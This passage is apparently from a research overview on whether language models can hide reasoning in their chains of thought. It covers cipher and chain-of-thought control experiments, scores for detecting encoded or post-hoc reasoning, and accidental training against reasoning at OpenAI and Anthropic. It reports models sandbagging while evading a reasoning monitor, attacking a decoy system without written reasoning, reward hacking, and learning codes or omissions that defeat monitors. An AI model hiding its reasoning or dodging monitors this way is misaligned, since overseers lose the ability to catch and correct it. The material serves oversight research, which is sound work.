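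Reasoning in an open cipher has also proved difficult without training. *All Code, No Thought* (2025), by Guo, Sleight and Roger, tested ten models on 28 ciphers. According to Karpov, it gives strong evidence that models of the time could not reason effectively in any non-trivial cipher without losing accuracy. Schulz's models learned encoded reasoning quickly, but they were trained on it, and their task needed a code of only a handful of words, one for each state. Learning a cipher for a whole language from a prompt is a much larger task.

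### Control over the chain of thought

Schulz and colleagues had models hide their working in ordinary answers. To hide reasoning from a monitor in deployment, a model would usually have to do it in its chain of thought, so it would also need control over that text. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models rarely followed instructions about their own reasoning, which made this need for control look like a second obstacle.

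The models usually understood the instruction, and often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but kept doing so. Larger models had somewhat more control, though the gains tapered off. Control fell when models thought for longer, and it fell by more than a factor of ten as an open model, a version of OLMo 3, was trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. An automated search for better prompts improved control on the instructions used in the search, but not much on new kinds. OpenAI did not know why control was so poor or whether it would stay that way.

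Models soon gained more control over their chains of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives figures for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in only 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The UK AI Security Institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol on its own test. Control still weakens over longer reasoning, but Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, reversing the earlier effect of training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. The increase in control coincided with a growing ability to solve problems without writing anything.

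Astra was asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. The text about the desk and mug probably contributed nothing, because the question only requires recalling one fact. Although the response looks a lot like steganographic reasoning, without a baseline it is evidence of control over what Astra writes and not of hidden reasoning.

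In a harder test, OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and told it to solve them secretly during a programming job and hide the answers in the code. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always detected this. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always failed some problems that it could usually solve openly. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot reason steganographically. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary, calls that claim unjustified. The test shows that Astra failed to hide the work when told to, against a monitor looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, but not what Astra could learn to do. Qwen also failed at the packing task when prompted, and twenty steps of training were enough to change that.

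Better control over written reasoning has already made it easier for models to hide things by leaving them out. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. Merely mentioning that a monitor was reading its reasoning made Astra write much less of it, and some successful attacks came with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

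### How much reassurance the difficulty gives

These results make steganographic reasoning a less likely explanation for a clean chain of thought, but they cannot rule it out. As an invented example, suppose an overseer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has the ability, and that a model with the ability would still fail a prompted test 40% of the time, because it refuses or the prompt doesn't bring the ability out. A model without it always fails. After a failed test, the suspicion should fall to

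(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 4.3%

Schulz and colleagues regard their experiments as an upper bound on what models would learn in practice, because they asked for the behaviour, rewarded it heavily and used very simple hidden problems. Planning to steal its own weights would be far harder for a model to hide than the position of a switch. But the researchers trained only open models and tested frontier models only by prompting, and there may be an easier code that they didn't think of. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by training a frontier model in the same way.

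The reassurance is strongest when a task needs long written reasoning and the visible text leaves few arbitrary choices. It is weaker for agents whose work involves many such choices, and it doesn't apply to misbehaviour that a model can plan without writing, a category that is growing. The UK AI Security Institute estimated how long a competition mathematics problem can be before a model that writes no reasoning fails half the time. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

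## What can tests on the written reasoning show?

Error injection requires researchers to know what the hidden working should contain, because they change one value and look for its consequences. Other tests alter the whole chain of thought and measure how much worse the model's answer gets, so researchers can use them even if nobody understands the text. These tests can show how a model uses its written reasoning, for example whether it relies on the exact wording, but not why it came to write that way.

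### Three changes to the text

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) proposes three scores. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer as usual, and the researchers record the probability p that it gives to that answer. They then change the text and record the new probability q of the same answer.

Necessity measures the effect of removing the text, which the researchers do by telling the model not to reason. Paraphrasability measures the effect of having a second language model reword the text while keeping its meaning and approximate length. Substantivity measures the effect of swapping in the same amount of reasoning about an unrelated task, such as a date calculation in place of work on a string of zeros and ones. The formulas are

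necessity = (log p − log q_removed) / −(log p + log q_removed)

paraphrasability = (log q_reworded − log p) / −(log q_reworded + log p)

substantivity = (log p − log q_swapped) / −(log p + log q_swapped)

Each score lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means the change made no difference. The subtraction is reversed for paraphrasability, so that score is negative when rewording hurts.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with the original reasoning, 0.2 with none, 0.3 after the paraphrase and 0.15 after the swap. The natural logarithms of 0.9 and 0.2 are about −0.105 and −1.609, so

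necessity = (−0.105 + 1.609) / (0.105 + 1.609) ≈ 0.88

The same calculation gives a paraphrasability of −0.84 and a substantivity of 0.89. Unrelated text of the same length is no substitute for the model's own text. A rewording that should have kept the meaning also removed most of the benefit, so the model was probably relying on something in the wording that the paraphraser did not preserve. Liu and colleagues expect this pattern from encoded reasoning.

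| Kind of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

In internalised reasoning, the model uses the extra tokens for computation but expresses none of that computation in them, so any text of the right length would work. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman studied an example in 2024, using strings of dots. In post-hoc reasoning, the model has its answer before it writes, so removing the text should have little effect on its performance.

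The tests cost little to run, but the tester has to be able to put altered text into the model's reasoning and see the probability of an answer. Companies that sell access to frontier models generally don't let customers alter the reasoning, so most outsiders could not run the tests on those models, although the developers could.

### Models built with known faults

Real models come with no independent record of whether their reasoning is encoded or post-hoc, so Liu and colleagues built models with each fault to see whether the scores would detect it. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model, to find the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate, calculate dates, and find the largest island in a grid. They chose tasks on which another small model, Qwen3-4B, scored at least 92.5% with reasoning and at most 18% without it.

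Each version of the model learned from 5,000 examples per task. For encoded reasoning, the examples contained correct working with the digits and key terms swapped for other words according to a fixed codebook. For internalised reasoning, they contained working from a different task, followed by the right answer. For post-hoc reasoning, the prompt included the right answer and the model learned to write out the normal working. A healthy control learned from the normal working without the answer in the prompt.

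The researchers calculated the scores before fine-tuning and at four checkpoints during it. They expressed each change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If average necessity fell from 0.8 to 0.6 and the spread was 0.1, d would be 2. Broadly, each fault lowered the score meant to detect it. Necessity fell in the post-hoc models, paraphrasability in the encoded ones and substantivity in the internalised ones.

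The paraphrase signal was clearest at the early checkpoints and then faded, most visibly on the island task. Why it faded is unknown. A developer who tested only the finished model could have missed a code that the same test had detected earlier. Liu and colleagues found it hard to teach encoded or internalised reasoning without losing accuracy, which may explain some of the unexpected scores.

The signal was also small. In a check with different paraphrasers, the average paraphrasability of encoded reasoning was between −0.02 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.06. The formula gives −0.04 if rewording lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to about 0.892, a far smaller effect than in the worked case. Because the scores vary so much, a single response is almost uninformative, and the test is useful only as an average over many. One possible reason for the weak signal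 is that a paraphraser told to keep the meaning may leave unfamiliar nouns unchanged, and the code consisted of such nouns.

Two of the faults were also easier to detect than natural ones would be. The prompt for the post-hoc models still contained the right answer when the researchers removed the reasoning, so the models could copy it. This confirms that necessity falls when a model has nothing to work out, but not that it would fall for a model that had reached an answer early without stating it. The internalised models were already writing about an unrelated task, so swapping in more unrelated text was unlikely to change much. These are reasonable first checks, but a fault that arose in ordinary training would probably be partial and might be mixed with others.

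### Scores that move for other reasons

The formulas can turn a tiny change in probability into a large score. Write a for −log p and b for −log q. Necessity and substantivity are then both

score = (b − a) / (b + a)

which depends only on the ratio of b to a. If the model is almost certain of its answer, a is close to zero, and even a very small b is many times larger. The table applies the formula to some invented cases.

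| Probability with the original text | Probability after the change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

In the top row, the model would give the same answer 99% of the time without any reasoning, yet the reasoning's necessity score is nearly as high as in the worked case. Post-hoc reasoning about an easy question could therefore appear necessary if the text made the model slightly more confident. A clumsy paraphrase that lowered the probability from 0.999 to 0.99 would give a paraphrasability of −0.82, which could be mistaken for evidence of a code.

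Comparing a model with its own baseline helps unless training has changed its confidence. Suppose training raises a model's probability for an answer from 0.9 to 0.999 with written reasoning, but leaves it at 0.5 without. The necessity score then rises from 0.74 to nearly 1, although the model is no worse at answering without the reasoning. Publishing the raw probabilities alongside the scores would make such cases easy to recognise.

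Where the text states the answer also affects the results. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, studied worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points when the solutions had no answer line. Garcia also gave models correct working that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63–100% of cases, one with 14 billion did so in 30%, and one with 32 billion in about 1%.

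Smaller models, at least, often copy the answer from their written reasoning. If a model did all its working in code and then stated the answer in plain English, a paraphrase would keep the answer and the model could copy it. Paraphrasability would be close to zero, and the test would miss the code. Removing the answer line before running the test would avoid this.

On some tasks, necessity and substantivity are high for any model that succeeds. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) proves this for problems whose steps have to happen in order, like the shell game. As the inputs get longer, a model without its own chain of thought can do no better than a calculation with a fixed number of sequential steps, which on the hardest of these problems means guessing. Filler or a restatement of the question cannot replace the chain, because neither contains the intermediate results. The theorem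 holds however the model was trained and whether or not the chain is readable or faithful. High necessity and substantivity scores on such a task therefore reflect the task more than the model.

Changing the text also puts a model in conditions it may never have seen in training. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation or stay silent. Without any reasoning, the model intervened almost every time, partly because the usual format was missing. Compared with a neutral filler control, the content of the reasoning had only a modest effect on the decisions. Substantivity provides a similar control because it keeps text in place, but that text is reasoning about the wrong task, which may itself confuse the model.

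The same model could appear to need its written reasoning more or less depending on how a researcher removes it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) removed reasoning in two ways. One replaced the model's text with an ellipsis but left worked reasoning in the prompt's examples, and the other also removed the reasoning from the examples. The first method probably made the task easier, because the model could still learn from the examples how to approach the problem.

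Paraphrasing a chain of thought can lower a model's accuracy even when the chain contains no hidden code. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that most models' reasoning became about 60% shorter when researchers reworded it partway through and let the model continue. The rewording seems to have removed expressions of doubt, so the models stopped early and made more mistakes. Liu's test avoids this particular problem because it rewords a finished chain and asks only for the answer.

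A model might also notice the alteration and deliberately change its behaviour. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found little sign of this in four large open models. Even when warned that someone might have edited their reasoning, the models were usually only modestly better than chance at telling whether anyone had, and without the warning they were at chance. They were better at spotting an irrelevant step, so the substantivity test may be the easiest to notice. The study could not include closed frontier models. Poor detection rules out only a deliberate reaction, since unfamiliar text can make a model perform worse even if it cannot report that anything is wrong.

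### Training on the paraphrase instead

Researchers can avoid unfamiliar conditions by training a model on reworded reasoning until the new style is normal for it. Fabien Roger of Anthropic did this in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025). He took 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had an older Claude model paraphrase them. He then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the originals had carried useful information in their wording or layout, the second copy should have done worse, but the two were almost equally accurate.

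Roger had reason to avoid paraphrasing while the model was working. In an exploratory test, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%, even with no rewording. An evaluator who had also paraphrased each block could easily have mistaken that loss for evidence of a code.

In the discussion of the post, Roger roughly estimates how much encoded reasoning the test could have missed. Assuming that paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any code, he calculates that the code contributed at most five times the observed gap between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points.

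Later work by Anwar and colleagues casts doubt on that assumption. They trained models to encode one fact about a loan applicant in a written summary, using six different schemes, and tested two paraphrasers. The milder paraphraser, adapted from Roger's instructions, left the fact recoverable at least 84% of the time in five of the six schemes, and in three it had no measurable effect on recovery. The more aggressive one worked better against codes based on formatting or wording, but it damaged the real content of 16% of the summaries, in one case changing annual expenses to monthly ones. Neither did much against schemes that relied on meaning, such as which facts the summary emphasised, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

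A poor paraphraser can therefore make encoded reasoning look ordinary by leaving the code intact, or make ordinary reasoning look encoded by losing a number the model needs. The same problem affects Liu's paraphrasability score, so a tester should first check the paraphraser on text with a known code and on ordinary text.

### The same signature from different causes

Even if all these problems were solved and a model clearly showed the signature of encoded reasoning, its scores might not reveal whether the opacity was incidental or selected. The opacity would be incidental if the model had drifted into a shorthand on long card puzzles, with no reader affecting its reward. It would be selected if a penalty had taught the model a code that a monitor could not read, as with the coin-tracking models that Skaf and colleagues trained. In both cases, the model would need the text, unrelated text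 would not help, and a paraphraser that misunderstood the private terms would hurt the model's performance, so the scores could be identical.

In Liu's own experiment, for example, the encoded models learned their codes by imitating examples, and no monitor's objection affected their training. Their opacity is therefore incidental by the counterfactual test, yet it still produced the signature. Liu and colleagues found a related result when they tested how much models depend on the text. Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the text did. The pattern was the same whether the models were trained with a correct reward or a random one.

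Comparing readers does not establish the cause of opacity either. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their steganographic gap cannot distinguish information a model hides intentionally from information the other reader is too weak to use. They suggest trying several readers of different ability, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is less likely to reflect a lack of skill. But even a capable reader could fail to follow an accidental shorthand it had never seen. If shorthand and learned evasion produce a signature equally often, finding that signature should not change an overseer's estimate of which one is present. Comparing training runs is a better way to tell them apart.

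The tests can still narrow down what needs explaining. If removing a strange word doesn't make the answer worse, researchers have little reason to look for a hidden meaning in it. If rewording a passage makes the answer much worse, they can try to work out which terms matter and what those terms stand for.

### Reasoning that passes all three

A chain of thought can pass all three tests and still omit what an overseer most needs to know. In the medical cases that Bürger and colleagues studied, models had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. If such a model gives that diagnosis a probability of 0.5 with its reasoning, necessity is at least 0.74. If unrelated text is no more useful than none, substantivity is about the same, and there is no obvious reason why rewording the reasoning should do harm. The reasoning would then pass all three tests, even though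 it almost never mentioned the influence of the patient's sex.

The scores don't reflect the omission because they measure only whether the text matters to the answer, and it can matter while leaving out other things that also do. A coding model that has learned not to mention its cheating could pass in the same way if it still needs to debug in writing to understand the program.

High necessity may still offer some protection against misleading cues, although the medical results show that this protection has limits. The forum post *Necessity protects chain of thought monitoring by prevention* reports tests in which such cues almost never changed a model's answer when the problem required written reasoning, but changed it up to 41% of the time when the reasoning was optional. In the worst case, a model followed the cue on 40% of problems, and only one of 489 chains of thought acknowledged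 the cue's influence. Necessity seems to have helped by making the models harder to mislead, rather than by making their written reasoning more likely to disclose what had misled them.

Researchers can look for influences that the written reasoning omits by changing the model's input without editing its reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes such a test on a model that predicts events from news articles. The researchers removed one article at a time and had the model forecast again. In 460 cases, this moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance, so it showed no detectable sign of the article's influence. Researchers must guess which inputs might matter, but this test can expose an influence that Liu's three scores would miss.

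Reasoning can also pass all three tests and still be too difficult for the monitor to follow, because the scores measure only how the text affects the model that wrote it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether weaker models could use stronger models' reasoning. The researchers gave two small models progressively longer portions of some 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models, and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. More accurate reasoning models tended to produce less helpful text, although the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped the small models.

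## How can the cause of the opacity be established?

Different causes can make two models' reasoning equally unreadable, so most of the evidence about the cause has to come from how developers trained them. The best evidence comes from repeating the training run without the suspected pressure. That is expensive, so researchers often have to rely on less direct evidence, such as which subjects the opacity affects, when it appeared and what the graders could see.

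### Training the model again

A matched run, such as the unpenalised one in Baker and colleagues' coding experiment, is the same as the original except that the model gets no reward for getting past the monitor. If the opacity appears only in the original run, the ordinary effects of training can't be the cause, because they would appear in both.

An earlier release is a poor substitute for a matched run. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines two abilities that can make models harder to monitor: reasoning without writing out the steps, and controlling what the chain of thought contains. Better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. Two successive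 releases may differ in all of these ways, so a developer who compared them could easily attribute opacity to a grader when something else caused it.

One run of each kind may also be too few. Suppose a monitor's catch rate has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across runs that differ only in their random seed. The difference between one penalised run and one unpenalised run then has a standard deviation of about 8 × √2 ≈ 11 points, so a gap of 20 could be luck. With four runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to about 6 points, and a gap of 20 is unlikely to be luck. Results do vary between runs in practice. The models that Skaf and colleagues trained, for example, learned a code in only one of three final runs on the coin task.

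### A comparison between subjects

Without a matched run, researchers can compare a subject that the penalty covered with one that it didn't. In an invented example, developers penalise reasoning that reveals tampering with tests. Before training, a monitor's recall, the share of cases it catches, is 95% for tampering and 90% for false claims to have checked a source. After training, it is 40% for tampering and 85% for false claims. The extra fall on the penalised subject is

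(95 − 40) − (90 − 85) = 50 points

If shorter reasoning and other general changes would have lowered the monitor's score by 5 points on both subjects, the remaining 50 points of the drop are specific to the penalty. That is a big assumption. The table adds a matched run, which could show that it is wrong.

| | Recall for tampering | Recall for false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 90% |
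| After training with the penalty | 40% | 85% |
| After training without the penalty | 80% | 86% |

Here tampering became harder to catch even without the penalty, perhaps because the model learned to do it with less thought. The penalty therefore accounts for 80 − 40 = 40 points, and the comparison between subjects overstated its effect by 10 points.

The comparison can also understate the effect if the penalty changed how the model writes about false claims. Hiding sometimes spreads to subjects that nobody penalised, as it did to medical questions in the experiment with small Qwen models. If the penalty caused the whole 5-point fall on false claims, and tampering would have stayed as easy to catch without it, the true effect on tampering would be 55 points.

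The researchers also need comparable measurements, which means using the same monitor at the same threshold on similar cases before and after training. They need enough cases on each subject, because a recall of 40% is a poor estimate if it comes from catching two cases out of five.

Even a real 50-point fall in recall may not mean that the model learned to hide. Suppose that the model tampered in 400 of 1,000 attempts before training, and the monitor missed 20. If the model tampers in only 33 of 1,000 attempts after training and the monitor again misses 20, recall is about 40%, but undetected tampering is no more common. The penalty has removed most of the tampering that the monitor could detect. If the model instead tampers in 200 attempts and the monitor misses 120, recall is again 40%, but undetected tampering is six times as common as before training. Researchers therefore need the number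 of missed cases as well as the recall.

### Does more pressure produce more opacity?

Researchers can also train several models with penalties of different strengths. The earlier example of 100 attempts started with 40 cheats that the chain of thought stated and 2 that it did not. If a stated cheat loses a share λ of its reward, the ratio of unstated to stated cheats after k rounds of training is

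unstated / stated = (2 / 40) × (1 / (1 − λ))^k

A monitor that catches only the stated cheats would then have these catch rates:

| Share of reward lost | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| 25% | 89% | 53% |
| 50% | 71% | 2% |
| 75% | 24% | Near 0% |

A steady pattern like this would be hard to explain by chance or by anything all the runs share. In the second row, the penalty looks almost harmless after three rounds but has removed nearly half of the monitor's catches after ten, so a short experiment could underestimate its effect. Real training may not follow this formula, but a weak effect in a small run is poor evidence that the same pressure is safe in a large one.

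A stronger penalty may also change the text in ways that have little to do with disguise. Guan and colleagues rewarded a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for any reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model became much harder to monitor, but mostly because it wrote far less. Partway through training, the length stabilized but monitorability kept falling. By then, some chains of thought consisted of a single filler word, such as "Weasel". The researchers thought this was unlikely to be steganography, though they could not fully rule it out. Comparing chains of thought of equal length would help separate the effect of brevity from the effects of anything else the model had learned.

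### Where and when did it appear?

In another run, Guan and colleagues penalised the model for mentioning three particular topics, one of which was reward hacking. Only one of their 13 evaluations, the one with impossible coding tasks, showed a decline, and it was small. A decline limited to one evaluation counts against causes that affect all of a model's text, such as a faulty server or a general drift into shorthand. It is weaker evidence against the model finding the penalised subject unusually difficult. Researchers could test this by moving the penalty to another subject in a new run and checking whether the decline moves with it.

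Because there was no gap elsewhere, Guan and colleagues suggest that a model whose developers accidentally put narrow pressure on its reasoning may not learn to obfuscate in all settings. However, they suspect the effect was small because the three topics rarely came up in training, and they did not run enough variations to make strong claims.

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, can show the order of events. If the text was already unreadable when the penalty began, the penalty did not start the problem, although it might have made it worse. A sharp change just after the developers added a new grader to the reward would suggest that the grader caused it, unless they changed something else at the same time.

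Reasoning length is one thing to check. When Guan and colleagues measured early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max throughout reinforcement learning, monitorability rose at first in both and then mostly held steady, except that it dipped considerably in the middle for Codex Max. These changes largely followed the amount of reasoning the models wrote. Someone who had only the checkpoints from before and during the dip might have looked for a grader that had taught the model to hide.

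An apparent decline in monitorability may not be real. One of the evaluations on o3 tested for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model answered questions about dangerous knowledge, and in one condition the researchers told it that showing such knowledge would prevent its deployment and supplied a wrong answer. The monitor seemed to become worse at detecting sandbagging late in training, but Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found that the model had almost stopped sandbagging by then. On some questions it happened to give more wrong answers in the condition with the warning, and the evaluation wrongly counted these as cases of sandbagging that the monitor had missed.

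To fix this, the researchers split the 30 attempts at each question in each condition. They use 18 to decide whether the warning had a real effect, and calculate the score from the other 12. If they used the same attempts for both, they would select questions where chance had exaggerated the effect and report the exaggerated result. With the new method, too few questions passed after about step 600 for the researchers to report a result.

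### Would a new reader do better?

A new monitor can show that the information is still in the text, and it can also give a clue to the cause. Suppose two monitors of different design each caught 90% of cheats before training, and only one influenced the reward. If that one catches 30% after training and the other catches 80%, general drift is an unlikely explanation, because there is no obvious reason for drift to affect one monitor so much more. If both catch 30%, the model may have drifted, or it may have learned an evasion that works on both. Comparing an old probe with a new one is less informative, because ordinary training can break the old one even without pressure to evade it.

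Successfully reversing a model's opacity does not by itself show whether the opacity was incidental or selected. Anwar and colleagues tried the same repair on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, one because of compression, one because of training against a monitor, and one because of fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The repair rewarded chains of thought that were informative about the model's own output, and it used neither labels nor a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three models.

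### What could the graders see?

If a complete record of grading inputs shows that no grader or rater ever saw the chain of thought, it rules out the most direct kind of selection, in which they penalize the chain of thought itself. The record would not rule out spillover from penalties on the output, or habits the model learned by imitating an earlier model.

Developers do not always know what their graders saw, and the configuration that they intended is not good enough evidence. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests reading a random sample of the exact text that reached the graders. If 8% of attempts exposed the reasoning, the chance that a sample of 100 would contain none of them is

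0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,000. For a fault that affected 0.01% of attempts, the same sample would miss it about 99% of the time. Redwood's other suggestion works better at scale. Developers can change the chain of thought in a finished attempt, leave everything else alone and grade it again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning is getting through. A positive result would show that the reasoning affected the reward, which is stronger than showing that the grader had access to it.

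Outsiders usually have no record of how much pressure training put on a model's chain of thought. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* found that many developers of open-weight models don't disclose this. The reasoning text is not a reliable guide either. In a post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, partly because those models seemed to write down intentions to misbehave quite readily. OpenAI later disclosed that its graders had seen some of the reasoning.

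### How OpenAI measures monitorability

To judge whether that exposure did any harm, OpenAI relied partly on the monitorability score that Guan and colleagues had developed. In its basic form, the score is

monitorability = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The monitor's score is the share of cheats it correctly flags multiplied by the share of honest attempts it correctly clears, with both shares defined as in the work of Xiong and colleagues. A monitor that flags 80% of cheats and clears 95% of honest attempts scores 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25.

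The monitorability score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, which makes it suitable for comparing models that cheat at different rates. For example, a monitor that is right about 99% of cheats and 99% of honest attempts scores about 0.98 whether cheats are common or rare. The share of its flags that are correct, however, falls from 99% when half of all attempts are cheats to 50% when only 1% are, even though the monitor is just as good at telling cheats from honest attempts.

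This also means that the score contains no information about how often the model cheats unseen. And in some of the evaluations, it can stay the same while the monitor gets worse. These evaluations add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The researchers then know that the hint caused at least

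(85 − 25) / 85 ≈ 71%

of the hinted answers. They can't tell which ones, so a monitor that flags at least 71% of them gets full marks for detection. In this example the true share is about 94%, because the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. A monitor could therefore slip from 94% to 71% without any loss of score.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the chains of thought of several released models to language-model graders during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of the disclosure, OpenAI discovered this after building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training.

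To test whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores, OpenAI first compared a grader that could see it with one that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning but had slightly different prompts. So the effect was not large, but this comparison could miss a small one. For example, if a change of prompt alone makes graders disagree on 3% of attempts, the comparison could not rule out that the reasoning altered 1% of scores. Redwood would prefer to know the average difference in reward between graders with and without access, taken over several prompts and divided by the usual spread of rewards.

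OpenAI also checked the monitorability score over the affected part of training and found that it stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found the score unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts, so the evidence for that model is weaker. Finally, it ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, and the properties it measured changed very little.

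Redwood Research concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that news of the exposure would otherwise have caused. For example, if the news alone had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would lower it to 1.2%. A large and easily measured effect was plausible beforehand, but OpenAI's results make it unlikely. Most of the remaining concern is about effects that the score would not detect.

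One example is Redwood's scenario of a wish for power that a model mentions in 0.1% of the affected attempts and then learns to leave out. If the grader marks down only those attempts, the share of all attempts that lose reward in this way is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

Redwood's review gives the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but it should be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. In a run of ten million attempts, the grader would therefore penalise 150 admissions, not 1,500. The review's figure is correct for another of its scenarios, in which access to the reasoning shifts 1% of the affected scores. Correcting the error weakens the scenario discussed here but does not refute it.

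The effect of so few penalties depends partly on how the admissions are spread across training. Suppose that they are equally common throughout, so 1.5% of them reach the affected grader, and that each of those loses its whole reward. In the simple model used earlier, the ratio of silent attempts to admissions would grow by a factor of 1 / 0.985 each round. It would be about 4.5 times its starting value after 100 rounds and about 93 times after 300. Real training is much noisier, and a model gets few chances to learn from something so rare. When Guan and colleagues penalised three topics, they attributed the small effect to how rarely the topics came up, which suggests that rarity does slow the learning.

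The score could easily fail to reflect the change. It measures how well a monitor detects a property when the model displays it in a test, for instance by cheating on an impossible coding task. A model might write about that kind of cheating as freely as before and still have stopped volunteering remarks about power in its ordinary work. Even a clear decline on one evaluation could be hard to see in the suite's average. If the score fell by 0.3 on one of 13 evaluations and stayed the same on the rest, the average would fall by only about 0.02.

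Redwood thinks a model like this would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning when it attempted one, so monitoring could still prevent damage, but overseers would lose an early sign that the model was misaligned. Redwood puts the chance that the exposure suppressed admissions of this kind at perhaps 3%. OpenAI employees told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough of the attempts, either themselves or using models, to notice admissions even if only one attempt in a thousand contained one.

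OpenAI's experiments with deliberate pressure do not settle the question, because they examined properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and other properties of the text may change faster or slower. Redwood would like to see versions that test whether a model stops mentioning rare bad tendencies. It would also be useful to know how the effect grows with the amount of training. Redwood assumes that a signal one ten-thousandth as strong needs about ten thousand times as many attempts to have the same effect. It knows of no strong evidence against this, but thinks that the teams who train frontier models probably know much more.

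The reassurance also depends on trust in OpenAI, which chose what to publish. Redwood found the conclusions reasonable on the evidence provided, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions after seeing a first version of the review. But Redwood does not think the evidence would convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its own chain of thought in 0.3% of cases when the text was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. This makes it unlikely that the model was deliberately disguising long stretches of reasoning, but it does not rule out that the graders selected for opacity.

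### Anthropic's exposure and the missing comparison

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a larger exposure, in which a technical error let the code that calculates rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which score text according to learned preferences. The affected episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

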